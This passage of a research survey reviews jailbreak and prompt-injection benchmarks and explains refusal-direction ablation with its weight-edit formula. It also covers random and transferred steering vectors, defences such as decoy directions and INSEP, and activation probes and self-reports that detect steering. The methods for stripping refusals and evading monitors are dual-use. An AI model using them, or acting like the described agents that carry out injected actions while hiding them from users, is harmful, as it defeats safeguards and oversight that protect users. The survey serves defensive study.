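| PAIR | Rewriting by a second model | 50% | 28.4% | 1.34 | 74,162 | 0.31 |
| PAP | Persuasion | 49% | 35.8% | 0.90 | 13,790 | 0.20 |
| Flip | Reordered text | 42% | 22.9% | 1.32 | 2,406 | 0.11 |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | Rewriting by a second model | 40% | 30.0% | 0.65 | 57,205 | 0.12 |
| Multijail | Translation | 30% | 19.2% | 0.95 | 1,827 | 0.18 |
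| CipherChat | Cipher | 27% | 3.7% | 0.14 | 3,890 | 0.27 |
| DrAttack | Splitting up the request | 26% | 11.4% | 2.62 | 13,734 | 0.12 |
| BON | Many random variations | 18% | 4.1% | 0.42 | 28,781 | 0.16 |

Small differences in success rate are weak evidence, because the judges that label attacks as successful make mistakes. When Xu and colleagues compared automated judges with human labels, the error in the overall success rate was 0.3 percentage points for a panel of models but nearly 12 for a single model that gave yes-or-no verdicts.

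The averages also hide large differences between the ten models, all of which are now well behind the frontier. LLM-Adaptive, the random search that did best in Boreiko and colleagues' tests, succeeded at least 91% of the time on six models and at most 5% of the time on the other four. Averaged over all the attacks, success ranged from 17% on OpenAI's o1-mini to 62% on Mistral 7B. Newer models weren't always safer, since the averages for DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3 235B were also about 62%.

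Xu and colleagues assembled a second set of malicious requests that overlaps very little with HarmBench. ReNeLLM and LLM-Adaptive never succeeded against Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 Max with HarmBench requests, but they succeeded 66% and 74% of the time with the new ones. The model may have learned to recognise HarmBench requests in particular. A test on familiar requests can therefore make a model look much safer than it is.

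For transfer between models, Xu and colleagues built prompts on four source models and tried them on three others. Average success ranged from 3.7% for CipherChat to 43.4% for LLM-Adaptive. They also computed

transfer ratio = success on the target model ÷ success on the source model

The ratio exceeds 1 when the target is easier to attack than the source. For instance, an attack that succeeds 5% of the time on a well-defended source and 10% on a weaker target has a ratio of 2. DrAttack has the highest ratio, 2.62, although only 11.4% of its prompts worked after transfer. It almost always failed on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the source models, so even modest success elsewhere produces a large ratio. The success rate after transfer is more useful to a defender than the ratio.

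The three target models, Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.2 3B, are all fairly small and open, so these results don't show how often the prompts would work on a commercial service with its own filters.

The number of tokens used per attack varied by a factor of 500, from 889 for CodeAttacker to 444,005 for LLM-Adaptive. CodeAttacker needs few tokens because it only inserts the request into a template, while LLM-Adaptive tests a long series of candidate suffixes.

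The last column of the table shows what Xu and colleagues call stability, which is how much the outcome varied across the ten prompts they made for each of 12 questions. A value of 0 means that all ten attempts at a question ended the same way, and 0.5 means that half of them succeeded. A low value isn't always good for the attacker, because an attack that fails every time also scores 0. BON, for example, has the lowest success rate of all and a variation of only 0.16.

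Xu and colleagues conclude that no attack does well on all four of effectiveness, transfer, computation and stability. ReNeLLM has the highest average success, but its results vary the most from one attempt to the next. LLM-Adaptive transfers best and is very stable, but needs far more computation than the others. CodeAttacker needs little computation and is stable and fairly effective, but only 18% of its prompts worked after transfer. Wang and Shu's contrast between steering and "prompt attacks" therefore depends heavily on their choice of GCG, a prompt attack that needs a lot of computation and produces suffixes that are easy to spot.

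### Why some jailbreaks transfer

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, looked for a way to predict which jailbreaks would transfer from one model to another. They applied 33 jailbreak methods to 313 harmful requests, producing 10,329 prompts, and collected ten answers to each prompt from each of 20 open models. A judge model scored every answer from 0 (safe or irrelevant) to 1 (fully helpful with the harmful request).

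They distinguish a jailbreak's strength from its success:

strength = average score of the ten answers

success = highest score among the ten answers

A prompt that produces one harmful answer and nine refusals is therefore successful but weak.

To compare two models, Angell and colleagues gave both of them the same 10,000 harmless prompts and recorded a hidden state for each prompt, about four-fifths of the way through the layers. For every prompt, they listed the 100 others with the closest hidden states in that model. The similarity of models A and B is then

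similarity = neighbour pairs found in both models ÷ neighbour pairs found in either

For example, if each model had four neighbour pairs and two were common to both, there would be six different pairs and the similarity would be 2 ÷ 6, or 0.33. The method works for models with activation vectors of different lengths because it compares only which prompts lie near each other. The prompts are harmless so that the models' refusals don't affect the result.

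Angell and colleagues then tested how well a jailbreak's strength on one model predicted its success on another, for all 380 source-target pairs. The prediction worked better the more similar the two models were. They found no pair of very similar models in which strong jailbreaks transferred poorly, although strong jailbreaks also transferred well between some dissimilar models. The relationship was stronger among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

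This correlation could have another cause, such as similar safety training. Angell and colleagues tested whether similarity itself matters by fine-tuning one model to imitate another's answers to harmless instructions, in three pairs of models from different families. In the pair that changed most, similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42. After the fine-tuning, jailbreaks that were strong on the imitating model worked better on the model it imitated, even though the fine-tuning data included none of that model's answers to harmful requests.

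This is fairly good evidence that jailbreaks exploit something in how models represent text, not just gaps in one developer's safety training. It doesn't show that similarity, as measured here, causes transfer, because the two didn't rise in step during fine-tuning. Angell and colleagues suggest this is because the measure covers only one layer, while a jailbreak's success depends on the whole model.

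Developers often combine the weights of several fine-tuned versions of one base model into a single "merged" model. Zhe and colleagues found that attacks transfer between merged models that share a base. They built suffixes on merges of three versions and tested them on merges of two others from the same base. They report consistently high success, even though each version had safety training and the attacker didn't know which versions the target combined. Since developers reuse a small number of popular base models, an attacker may only need to know which one a product started from.

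### When the attacker isn't the user

Prompt injection and jailbreaking need separate measurements because in prompt injection the user is the victim, and the attacker usually wants the agent to take an action, such as sending money or leaking a password. The malicious text could be anywhere in what the agent reads, so a filter has to check all of it, and most of it is nothing like a chat message.

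*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin et al., 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 leading models of late 2025. To succeed, an attack generally had to make the agent carry out a harmful action and leave no sign of it in the final answer to the user. Attacks succeeded against all 13 models, at rates from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. At 0.5%, an attacker needs about 200 attempts per success on average, which is manageable for someone who can automate them. Successes also kept rising roughly in proportion to attempts, so participants weren't running out of ideas.

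Because attackers had to conceal the attack, the competition tested stealth as well as success. The victim could find the harmful action in the agent's log, but Dziemian and colleagues argue that such logs are too long and complex for people to check in practice. Attackers also had the advantage of seeing the conversation before writing the injection and knowing exactly which action to aim for.

Some strategies worked across several model families and on 21 of the 41 tasks in the competition. This result may overstate how easily attacks transfer, because participants could adapt an idea that had worked on one model before trying it on the next. Dziemian and colleagues published 95 attacks that had succeeded against Qwen but, when reused unchanged, failed against every closed model.

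*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo et al., 2026) tested 19 models as agents that run commands on a computer, using 40 tasks and 56 kinds of attack. On average, 19.6% of attacks succeeded, and the rate for individual models ranged from 3.2% to 41.9%. These rates aren't comparable with the competition's because the attacks in *INFUSE* didn't have to be concealed, some of its models were small or old, and the competition's attempts included many rough drafts.

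Nguyen and colleagues also tried several defences on a subset of cases where attacks often worked. Adding warnings and instructions to the agent's prompt reduced the attack success rate from 58.2% to 14.3%, though some models then did worse at their real tasks. Guard models, which classify text as safe or unsafe, left the rate at about 44%. They were built for chat, where the user's message or the model's reply is harmful in itself, but an injected instruction may look like an ordinary line in a configuration file.

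*Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) tested 15 injection detectors on the text that an agent's tools return, such as calendar entries and bank records. Liu first ran the correct sequence of tool calls for each task, with no attack and no language model, so every output was certain to be harmless. Liu then planted attacks, repeated the same calls, and labelled an output as injected if it had changed. The table gives detection rates for five of the detectors on three benchmarks, at a false-alarm rate of 1%. The last column is the share of harmless AgentDojo tasks that each detector would interrupt at its default setting.

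| Detector | AgentDojo | τ-bench | BIPIA | Harmless tasks interrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% | 0.0% |
| Wolf Defender | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% | 3.1% |
| Prismor | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% | 17.5% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% | 2.1% |
| PIGuard | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% | 59.8% |

PIGuard was the best of the 15 detectors on BIPIA and nearly useless on AgentDojo. Liu traced this to its training data, which contained more than 1,100 examples in BIPIA's format. Training on the wording of an attack did not help by itself. PIGuard's training data included most of the attacks that Liu used in τ-bench, but only as short prompts. When the attacks were inside tool outputs, PIGuard caught 52.1% of those it had been trained on and 55.8% of the rest. Horizon-Labs did best on both agent benchmarks, although Liu found none of their attacks in the parts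 of its training data that were available to check. It had been trained on injections hidden in documents and tool outputs, so training on the kind of text where attacks appear seems to matter more than training on the specific attacks.

False-alarm rates were more predictable than detection rates. A detector that often flagged harmless outputs on AgentDojo usually did so on τ-bench too. Because an AgentDojo task involves three or four tool outputs on average, a detector that flags 1% of harmless outputs would interrupt about 3% of harmless tasks, and a larger share of longer ones.

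Liu regards the detection rates as upper bounds, since nobody designed the attacks to evade a particular detector. Detection also depends on the attack's goal. Every AgentDojo attack is meant to trigger an action, but some BIPIA attacks only give the model an unrelated, harmless task. No detector except PIGuard caught more than 39% of these BIPIA attacks.

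## Experiments on steering and editing a model's internals

An attacker who has a model's weights can look for the part of the computation that produces refusals and switch it off, rather than having to find a prompt that avoids a refusal. The 2023 steering attack only partly succeeded at this. Later researchers found a simpler method, and others have tested how well such interventions carry over to new requests, languages, tasks and models.

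### One direction for refusal

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they recorded the activations at the end of the prompt for 128 harmful instructions and 128 harmless ones, then subtracted the harmless average from the harmful one. They calculated this difference at every layer and at several token positions, and kept the version that controlled refusals best on a separate set of instructions. Scaled to length one, it is the refusal direction *r*. Directional ablation removes it from an activation *x*:

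*x*′ = *x* − *r*(*r*′*x*)

Here *r*′ is *r* written as a row, so *r*′*x* measures how far *x* points along *r*. For example, if *r* is (0.6, 0.8) and *x* is (5, 0), then *r*′*x* is 3. Subtracting 3 × (0.6, 0.8) from *x* leaves (3.2, −2.4), which has no component along *r*. Arditi and colleagues did this at every layer and every token, so that no later layer could put the direction back.

Removing the direction led the models to answer many harmful requests they had previously refused, and adding it to the activations made them refuse harmless requests. One model declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. Together, these results are good evidence that the direction helps cause refusals and doesn't merely accompany them. Arditi and colleagues caution that the direction may represent something like "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal itself.

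### Making the change once, in the weights

An activation is a sum of contributions from the model's input layer and from each later layer. Each contribution is a weight matrix *W* multiplied by some vector *u*, so subtracting the refusal direction from the result is the same as subtracting it from the matrix:

*Wu* − *r*(*r*′*Wu*) = (*W* − *rr*′*W*)*u*

An attacker can therefore replace every matrix that contributes to the activations with *W* − *rr*′*W*. The edited model behaves exactly as if the direction were ablated during inference, and runs at normal speed. This edit is often called abliteration.

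Steering adds the same vector to every activation, however far the activation already points in that direction, while ablation removes only the component already present. This probably explains why ablation affected the model's prediction of ordinary text less than adding a vector did in Arditi and colleagues' comparison. Editing the weights is also more convenient than steering, but a hash check would reveal the change.

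Fine-tuning takes more computation than ablation. The attacker trains the model on harmful requests paired with harmful answers until it stops refusing, and several teams had shown by 2023 that this works with little loss of general ability. Ablation needs harmful requests but no harmful answers or gradients, because the attacker only has to run the model and average its activations. Fine-tuning is more flexible, however, because it can teach the model new skills, while ablation only exposes what the model can already do, and because customers of a hosted fine-tuning service can use it without access to the weights. Qi and colleagues found in 2023 that even fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusals by accident.

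Arditi and colleagues compared the weight edit with prompt attacks on 159 HarmBench requests. The table gives attack success rates. The system prompt contains the developer's standing instructions and comes before the user's message. The GCG figures are for a separate suffix optimised for each request, with the system prompt in place.

| Model | Edited weights, with system prompt | Edited weights, no system prompt | GCG, with system prompt |
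|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 22.6% | 79.9% | 34.5% |
| Llama 2 13B | 6.9% | 61.0% | 28.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 4.4% | 62.9% | 36.0% |
| Qwen 7B | 79.2% | 74.8% | 79.5% |
| Qwen 14B | 84.3% | 74.8% | 83.5% |
| Qwen 72B | 78.0% | 79.2% | not reported |

With the system prompt in place, GCG did better than the edit on Llama 2 and about equally well on Qwen. The owner of a private copy can delete the system prompt, so the middle column is the better guide to what that attacker can achieve. That column isn't a fair comparison with GCG, because someone running GCG on a private copy could also delete the system prompt. The edit's clearest advantage is that one change works for every request, whereas each of these suffixes needed a new search.

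### Is there really only one direction?

*Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, reports that Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) identified families of directions that can each control refusal. Zhao and colleagues (2025) separated a direction for refusal from a direction for harmfulness. Some jailbreaks suppress only the refusal direction, so the activations can still indicate that a request is harmful while the model answers it.

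*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports geometrically distinct directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals on safety grounds and refusals of unclear requests. But steering along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and wrongly refusing harmless ones. The choice of direction affected how the model refused more than whether it refused.

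The extra directions don't seem to act as a backup. In *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, Coalson and Hong (2026) found that removing a single direction sharply increased attack success in each of four models. They also tested six kinds of prompt jailbreak and found that these reduced how strongly harmful prompts activated the refusal direction by up to 83%. Arditi and colleagues had seen a similar drop with one GCG suffix on a small Qwen model. The suffix drew the model's attention away from the harmful instruction, and activation of the refusal direction fell to about the level of a harmless prompt, whereas a random suffix of the same length had little effect. Prompt attacks and internal attacks therefore often disable the same mechanism in different ways.

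### Transfer to new requests, even from random directions

The refusal direction transfers well to new requests. Arditi and colleagues found it using one set of instructions and tested it on another, whereas Wang and Shu apparently didn't use separate sets for their steering vectors.

An attacker may not need to find the refusal direction. In *The Rogue Scalpel*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025) added vectors in random directions to the activations of several open models. They tested 1,000 such vectors on each of 100 harmful requests and had another model judge the answers, counting incoherent ones as safe. Across all combinations of vector and request, Llama 3 8B complied 17% of the time and Qwen2.5 7B 10%, compared with about zero without steering. For requests about malware and hacking, Llama 3 8B complied 27% of the time.

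These vectors were large, ranging from three-quarters to twice the length of a typical activation. The result suggests that refusal training covers only the activations that normally occur, but it doesn't mean that any slight disturbance stops a model from refusing.

Most individual vectors transferred poorly. Korznikov and colleagues tested 1,000 vectors from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into features people can interpret. About two-thirds of the vectors led the model to comply with at least five of the 100 requests, but the most effective one succeeded on only 49, and success on one category of request hardly predicted success on another. The most effective vector represented "brand identity", which a company might innocently use to adjust a model's writing style. The researchers also used it through a public steering service, where it led the model to comply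 with two harmful requests.

Korznikov and colleagues found that averaging random vectors that worked on one request produced a vector that also worked on others. They averaged 20 such vectors, all effective on the same request, and tested the result on the other 99 requests. Compliance was about four times as high as with ordinary random vectors. It rose from 5.7% to 63.4% for Falcon 3 7B and roughly doubled to 50.4% for Llama 3 70B, though the method worked badly on Qwen2.5 32B.

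Simple geometry could explain the improvement. Suppose that each of the successful vectors points slightly along some shared direction that weakens refusals, by an amount *c*, and is otherwise random. Averaging 20 of them keeps *c* but shrinks the random part to about 1/√20 of its length. Scaling the average back to length one then gives

component along the shared direction ≈ √20 × *c* ≈ 4.5*c*

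Korznikov and colleagues didn't test this explanation, and compliance may not rise in proportion to the component. Their attacker only needs to be able to add vectors and read the answers, which a company that sells steering as a service lets its customers do. The attacker doesn't need access to weights or gradients.

### Transfer between languages

Wang and colleagues (2025), a different team from Wang and Shu, translated harmful and harmless requests into 13 languages and found that a refusal direction from English removed almost all refusals in the others. Directions from German, Chinese and Thai worked nearly as well. However, most of these languages have plenty of training text, and the models already generally refused harmful requests in them.

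In *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, Ivanova (2026) repeated the experiment with Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik on one model, Qwen2.5 14B. The table shows the share of harmful requests the model complied with after Ivanova removed a direction taken from each language.

| Direction taken from | Requests in English | Requests in Belarusian |
|---|---|---|
| None (unmodified model) | 0.05 | 0.25 |
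| English | about 1 | 0.99 |
| Belarusian | 0.93 | at least 0.90 |
| Bashkir | 0.06 | 0.44 |
| Tajik | 0.33 | 0.72 |

The Bashkir direction had almost no effect on English requests, and the Tajik direction had a limited effect, probably because the method needs contrasting examples. The unmodified model already complied with 88% of harmful requests in Bashkir and 92% in Tajik, so its activations for harmful and harmless requests in those languages hardly differed, and subtracting one average from the other gave mostly noise.

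High starting rates also make raw figures misleading. Ivanova therefore calculated how much of the remaining room for compliance each intervention used up:

effect = (compliance after − compliance before) ÷ (1 − compliance before)

The Bashkir direction scored −1.30 on Bashkir requests because removing it lowered compliance from 0.88 to 0.72. Ivanova concludes that directions from Bashkir and Tajik don't reliably change refusals in any language. That is fair for Bashkir but a little strong for Tajik, because the Tajik direction has a substantial effect on Belarusian requests, scoring about 0.63 by the same formula.

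These failures hardly limit attackers, because they can take the direction from English. Attackers who write in Tajik also have little need to modify the model.

### Transfer between tasks

Removing refusals affects many kinds of harmful request because a model refuses them all in a similar way. Other behaviours may depend more on the setting. In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026) made vectors for 36 features of writing style, such as a formal tone, rhyme or a preference for rhetorical questions. They derived the vectors from answers to short general questions, then used them to steer two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, as the models summarised documents and wrote emails.

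The vectors' effects changed markedly between settings. Those for writing in the second person and for organising text under headings lost much of their effect in both models, while the vector for writing like a tweet became much stronger. More vectors lost their effect on summaries than on emails, perhaps because summaries are usually impersonal. Applying several vectors at once also weakened each of them.

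Part of the change may come from the measurements, since Subbiah and colleagues scored the original questions and the later tasks with different judge models and scales. The experiment also tested style rather than safety, so it doesn't show that an attack on refusals would fade when the model moves from answering questions to writing emails. But it does make it risky to assume that a vector tested on one kind of task will work on another. Wang and Shu tested each vector only on the behaviour it was built for, so their results can't show whether vectors work across tasks either.

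### Carrying a direction into another model

Two teams have found ways to translate a steering vector from one model's activations into another's.

Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, ran the same text through a small and a large model from one family and learned a linear map between their activations:

activation in the large model ≈ activation in the small model × *P* + *b*

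A steering vector is the difference between two activations, so *b* cancels out and multiplying the vector by *P* is enough to translate it. Chen and colleagues used this method to transfer vectors that set the language of a reply from Gemma 2 2B to Gemma 2 9B. Some of the translated vectors worked about as well as the large model's own, others hardly worked, and few fell in between. Chen and colleagues didn't test refusals or other safety behaviour.

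Kim and Han (2026), in *Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations*, translated between different families. They ran 300 ordinary prompts, which they call anchors, through every model. They then described a direction by how closely it pointed towards each anchor's activation, which gave 300 numbers whatever the size of the model. After averaging these numbers over several source models, they built a vector for a new model out of that model's own anchor activations:

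*v* = *c*₁*a*₁ + *c*₂*a*₂ + … + *c*₃₀₀*a*₃₀₀

Here *c*₁ is the average score for the first anchor and *a*₁ is the new model's activation for it, after subtracting the average over all the anchors. Directions for the same behaviour agreed closely across Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Phi, with an average cosine similarity of 0.79, where 1 means identical. Gemma's directions had an average similarity of only 0.19 to those of the other models.

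Kim and Han used the translated refusal direction to steer Mistral 7B. The refusal rate differed by 22 to 46 percentage points, depending on the benchmark, between steering strongly away from refusal and steering strongly towards it. These differences combine the effects of steering in both directions, so steering away from refusal must have lowered the rate by less than 46 points, unless steering towards refusal had no effect.

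Both methods require the attacker to read the new model's activations. An attacker with that access could usually compute a refusal direction for the model directly, using a few hundred harmful and harmless prompts. Translation only saves the attacker from assembling those prompts, and it doesn't help against a closed model.

### What happens to the answers

A model that has stopped refusing is more useful to an attacker if it still answers well. Arditi and colleagues ran standard benchmarks on their edited models. For the largest model in each of five families, scores on the general-knowledge test MMLU changed by between −1.4 and +0.1 percentage points, and scores on school-level mathematics problems by between −0.7 and +1.5. TruthfulQA scores fell in all five, by 1.0 to 3.5 points. Many TruthfulQA questions concern conspiracy theories and stereotypes, which are close to the subjects that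 models refuse to discuss, so removing refusals may directly affect the answers. The fall is much smaller than the one Wang and Shu produced by deliberately steering against truthfulness.

However, general benchmarks don't measure how well a model performs harmful tasks. Young (2026), in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, cites an experiment in which removing one direction raised the rate of unsafe compliance from 0.10 to 0.47 but the score on security tasks only from 0.46 to 0.50. In another experiment that Young cites, edited coding models agreed to insert security flaws into programs, but their success rate depended on model size.

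Steering usually damages answers more than ablation does because researchers have to choose its strength. In the random-vector experiments, compliance rose with strength only up to a point, after which the text became incoherent. Subbiah and colleagues tuned the strength of every style vector to keep the writing coherent, and for some styles they found no strength that was effective and kept it coherent.

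### Are newer models harder to edit?

Arditi and colleagues tested models released by early 2024, and developers have since changed how they train models. The developer of Arbitrary-Rank Ablation (ARA), a newer editing method, claims that removing a direction increasingly fails on recent models. ARA adjusts selected weight matrices so that their outputs for harmful prompts resemble their outputs for harmless ones, without looking for a direction.

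Young tested the claim on five pairs of older and newer open-weight models, with two pairs from Qwen and one each from Gemma, OLMo and Mistral. The newer models included Qwen3.8 27B and Gemma 4 31B. Young edited each model with three or four direction-based methods and with ARA, allowing every method the same number of attempts and the same limit on how far it could change the model's first output token. A separate model then counted refusals on 972 harmful prompts not used in the editing.

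After direction-based editing, the newer model's refusal rate in each pair ranged from 1 percentage point below the older model's to 37 points above it. After ARA, it ranged from 26 points below to 34 points above. Only the increase for OLMo with direction-based methods was clearly larger than the variation between repeated runs. The newer Gemma also seemed harder to edit with these methods than the older one, but the increase in refusals came entirely from a collection of requests for malicious code. On public benchmarks, the newer Gemma refused less than the older one.

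This is reasonable evidence against a general rule that each generation resists editing better than the last. It is weaker evidence about particular models, because Young ran ARA only once on each. A model that keeps many of its refusals after a fixed number of attempts might lose them to an attacker who tries for longer. The remaining refusals also do not necessarily come from better safety training, since changes to a model's architecture can make an edit less effective.

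### Hiding the refusal direction

In 2026, researchers proposed defences that try to make the refusal direction hard to find, give the model backup refusal directions, or mix the activations for harmful and harmless prompts so that averaging them reveals little.

*Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases* (Truong, 2026) introduces AMRA, which hides the refusal direction by rewriting it. AMRA edits the matrices that produce the refusal signal so that they output small random vectors instead, then edits later matrices so that they respond to those vectors as they did to the original signal. Llama 3 8B had a refusal score of 10.0 before any attack. After ablation, it scored 5.7 without the defence and 7.8 with it. For Gemma 2 9B, the defence raised the score after ablation from −16.0 to −1.3, still far below the original 7.1, and accuracy on mathematics problems fell from 56% to 34%.

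*Decoy Direction Optimization* (Muhamed, Diab and Smith, 2026) leaves the real refusal signal in place and adds a stronger false one. The method repurposes a few little-used neurons to add large vectors at right angles to the refusal direction when a prompt is harmful. An attacker who looks for the refusal direction by subtracting the average activations on harmless prompts from those on harmful prompts then finds mostly the decoy. Standard ablation succeeded on 85.1% of harmful requests with the undefended Llama 3 8B and on 1.8% with the defended one. With the defence, success stayed at or below 8% in the five other model families in the main comparison, and benchmark scores hardly changed.

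The decoys were less effective against stronger attacks. Heretic, an automated tool that tries many versions of the edit, succeeded 18% of the time, down from 88.7%. An attacker who knew about the defence and adapted to it succeeded up to 65% of the time, compared with 58% against the best defence that retrains the whole model. Muhamed and colleagues also prove a limit on how much the attacker's estimated direction can overlap with the real one, but the proof doesn't limit the attack's success rate or cover an attacker who keeps making new estimates.

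### Duplicating it, or making it inseparable

Coalson and Hong give the model several refusal mechanisms. They find a direction whose removal disables refusals, remove it, and train the model to refuse without it. They then find the new direction, remove both, and train again. Each round should add another way of refusing, so that an attack that suppresses one leaves others working.

Coalson and Hong tested this on five models against six kinds of prompt jailbreak. The attacks succeeded 1.6% of the time on average, and their success rate fell by at least 90% on every model. The trained models still answered 88.5% of harmless requests. The 1.6% figure doesn't apply to attackers who edit the weights, because they can look for further directions in the finished model.

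Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, train the model so that harmful and harmless prompts overlap along the refusal direction. They project the activations onto that direction and measure

separability = (difference between the two averages)² ÷ (sum of the two variances)

If the averages were 4 apart and each group had a variance of 1, the separability would be 4² ÷ (1 + 1), or 8. Moving the averages to within 1 of each other would reduce it to 0.5. The training lowers separability while also rewarding the model for giving the same refusals and harmless answers as before. The model then has to represent refusal in a way that a simple difference of averages doesn't capture.

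Brugere and colleagues compared INSEP with six other defences on eight models. The table gives some of their results for Qwen2.5 7B. Harm is a classifier's average score, from 0 to 1, for how far the edited model complied. The overall score is the product of safety, answer quality and retained knowledge, so a model can't score well by producing nonsense. ReFAT and ART train a model to keep refusing after someone removes the refusal direction, and Representation Rerouting trains it to interrupt harmful computation.

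| Defence | Harm after ablation | Harm after Heretic | Coherent answers | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.85 | 99% | 0.47 |
| INSEP | 0.05 | 0.17 | 100% | 0.86 |
| ART | 0.16 | 0.60 | 98% | 0.61 |
| Representation Rerouting | 0.80 | 0.91 | 99% | 0.46 |
| AMRA | 0.04 | 0.05 | 54% | 0.42 |
| ReFAT | 0.73 | 0.85 | 99% | 0.29 |

AMRA had the lowest harm scores, but nearly half of its answers were incoherent, so a harm score alone would make a broken model look safest. INSEP had the best average overall score on all eight models, with a mean of 0.80, compared with 0.47 for undefended models. Each of the other six defences did worse than no defence on at least two models.

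Results for the same defence can also vary greatly between studies. ReFAT held standard ablation to 4.4% on Llama 3 8B in tests by Muhamed and colleagues but did little for Qwen2.5 7B in tests by Brugere and colleagues. Brugere and colleagues designed both INSEP and the overall score, so an independent comparison would be valuable. It could include the decoy defence, which appeared after their tests.

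The simulated attackers used prompts that largely overlapped with INSEP's training data, although INSEP also worked when they used separate prompts. Brugere and colleagues didn't test attackers who optimise a new direction on the defended model. INSEP might also make some hidden-state filters less accurate, because it reduces the difference between harmful and harmless prompts along one direction.

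A developer has to apply any of these defences before first releasing a model. Truong points out that if the original weights are already public, an attacker can ignore the defended version and edit the original.

Neither Muhamed and colleagues nor Brugere and colleagues tested their defences against fine-tuning, in which an attacker retrains the model on harmful examples. Protection against fine-tuning doesn't stop ablation. Young cites tests on Llama 3.1 8B in which ablation succeeded 79% to 98% of the time against models hardened against fine-tuning, compared with 99% for the unprotected model. ART is meant to be added to such a defence, but Brugere and colleagues tested it only on its own.

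## Experiments on detecting internal manipulation

Wang and Shu call steering stealthy because it leaves the prompt unchanged. But the user could still notice its effects in the answers, and the operator (whoever runs the model) could also inspect the activations. The model itself might detect the steering too, because its later layers process the altered activations.

Users are the least able to detect internal manipulation. They can tell from an abusive answer that something is wrong, but not whether the cause is steering, poisoned data or a prompt injection. A plausible falsehood gives them no sign that anything is wrong. Most users also have no clean copy of the model to compare answers with. Researchers have therefore concentrated on whether the operator or the model itself can detect the manipulation.

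### Monitoring the activations

An operator can look for steering with a probe on the model's activations, similar to the hidden-state filters that catch jailbreaks. In *SteeringFrames*, Bissenali, Kang and Gkioxari (2026) tested such probes on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a vision-language model. Their attack adds a border to an image, which changes the model's activations in roughly the way a steering vector would. Although it is a prompt attack, it can therefore test whether a monitor detects the activation pattern that steering produces.

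The probe measures how far the activation at the prompt's last token points along a chosen direction. It raises an alarm if the value falls outside the range seen with an ordinary border, which is set to allow 5% false alarms. On 96 new prompts, a probe that checked the same direction as the attack flagged 91% to 100% of cases, depending on the behaviour the border was meant to cause. Probes on random directions flagged a median of between 6% and 49%. A border of random noise of the same size set off the alarm on at most 7% of prompts, so the probe was responding to the steering and not to the altered pixels. This fits the matched-filter theory, in which knowing the direction makes a large difference to detection.

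A 5% false-alarm rate would be far too high for catching rare attacks on a busy service, but it is low enough for detecting an intruder who steers every request. The probe would normally flag about 5 prompts in every 100, and under such an attack it would flag at least 91. The operator could see that something had changed without working out which individual alarms were real.

Normally, a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher along the refusal direction than a randomly chosen harmless one 99% of the time. With a border that made the model comply with harmful requests, this fell to 55%, close to chance. A monitor that uses the refusal direction to recognise harmful requests would therefore stop working when the attack succeeds.

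These results come from one fairly small model. A vector added directly to the activations should be at least as easy to detect, since the border only imitates such a vector, but Bissenali and colleagues don't report testing this. A probe also can't help if the operator is the attacker, or if an intruder controls the monitoring software as well as the model.

### Training models to report steering

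Fonseca Rivera and Africa tested whether a model can detect that it is being steered. They fine-tuned seven models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, to answer questions such as "Do you detect any injected thoughts?"

The experiments used a steering vector for each of 500 concepts, including apples, courage and sleeping. Each vector was the activation for a request to describe the concept minus the average activation for 152 everyday words. The vector was added at the last token of the prompt, about two-thirds of the way through the layers.

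In half of the detection examples, the model had to report the vector and name its concept. In another quarter, the prompt suggested the wrong concept. The last quarter had either no vector or a random vector of the same length, and the correct answer was that there was no injected thought.

The table shows results for 121 concepts that weren't in the training data. The last two columns come from a separate test on 150 factual questions, in which the researchers steered five of the models towards a particular wrong answer.

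| Model | Detection before training | Detection after training | Concept named after training | Steered to wrong answer, before training | Steered to wrong answer, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 7.9% | 95.5% | 71.2% | 21.2% | 34.8% |
| QwQ 32B | 5.8% | 94.8% | 70.8% | not tested | not tested |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0% | 90.8% | 78.2% | 14.1% | 39.6% |
| Llama 3 70B | 1.7% | 86.9% | 68.5% | not tested | not tested |
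| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.6% | 85.5% | 71.4% | 24.2% | 28.6% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 0.0% | 50.0% | 38.9% | 33.0% | 45.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 8.1% | 43.3% | 29.1% | 33.0% | 42.6% |

None of the trained models raised a false alarm in the main test's 125 trials without a vector, but a model with a true false-alarm rate of 1% would have more than a one-in-four chance of the same result. Gemma's false-alarm rate was 4% to 6% in another test, which varied the token at which the vector was added. The false-alarm rate is therefore low but probably not zero.

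Gemma detected none of the vectors at strength 0.5, 56% at strength 1 and 94% at strength 2. A vector designed to make the untrained Qwen 2.5 32B comply with harmful requests raised compliance only from 1% to 2% at strength 4, and to 13% at strength 16. This suggests that a vector may have to be much stronger to break a model's alignment than to be detectable. But the two results come from different models and different kinds of vector, and Fonseca Rivera and Africa don't report whether the trained models could detect the compliance vector.

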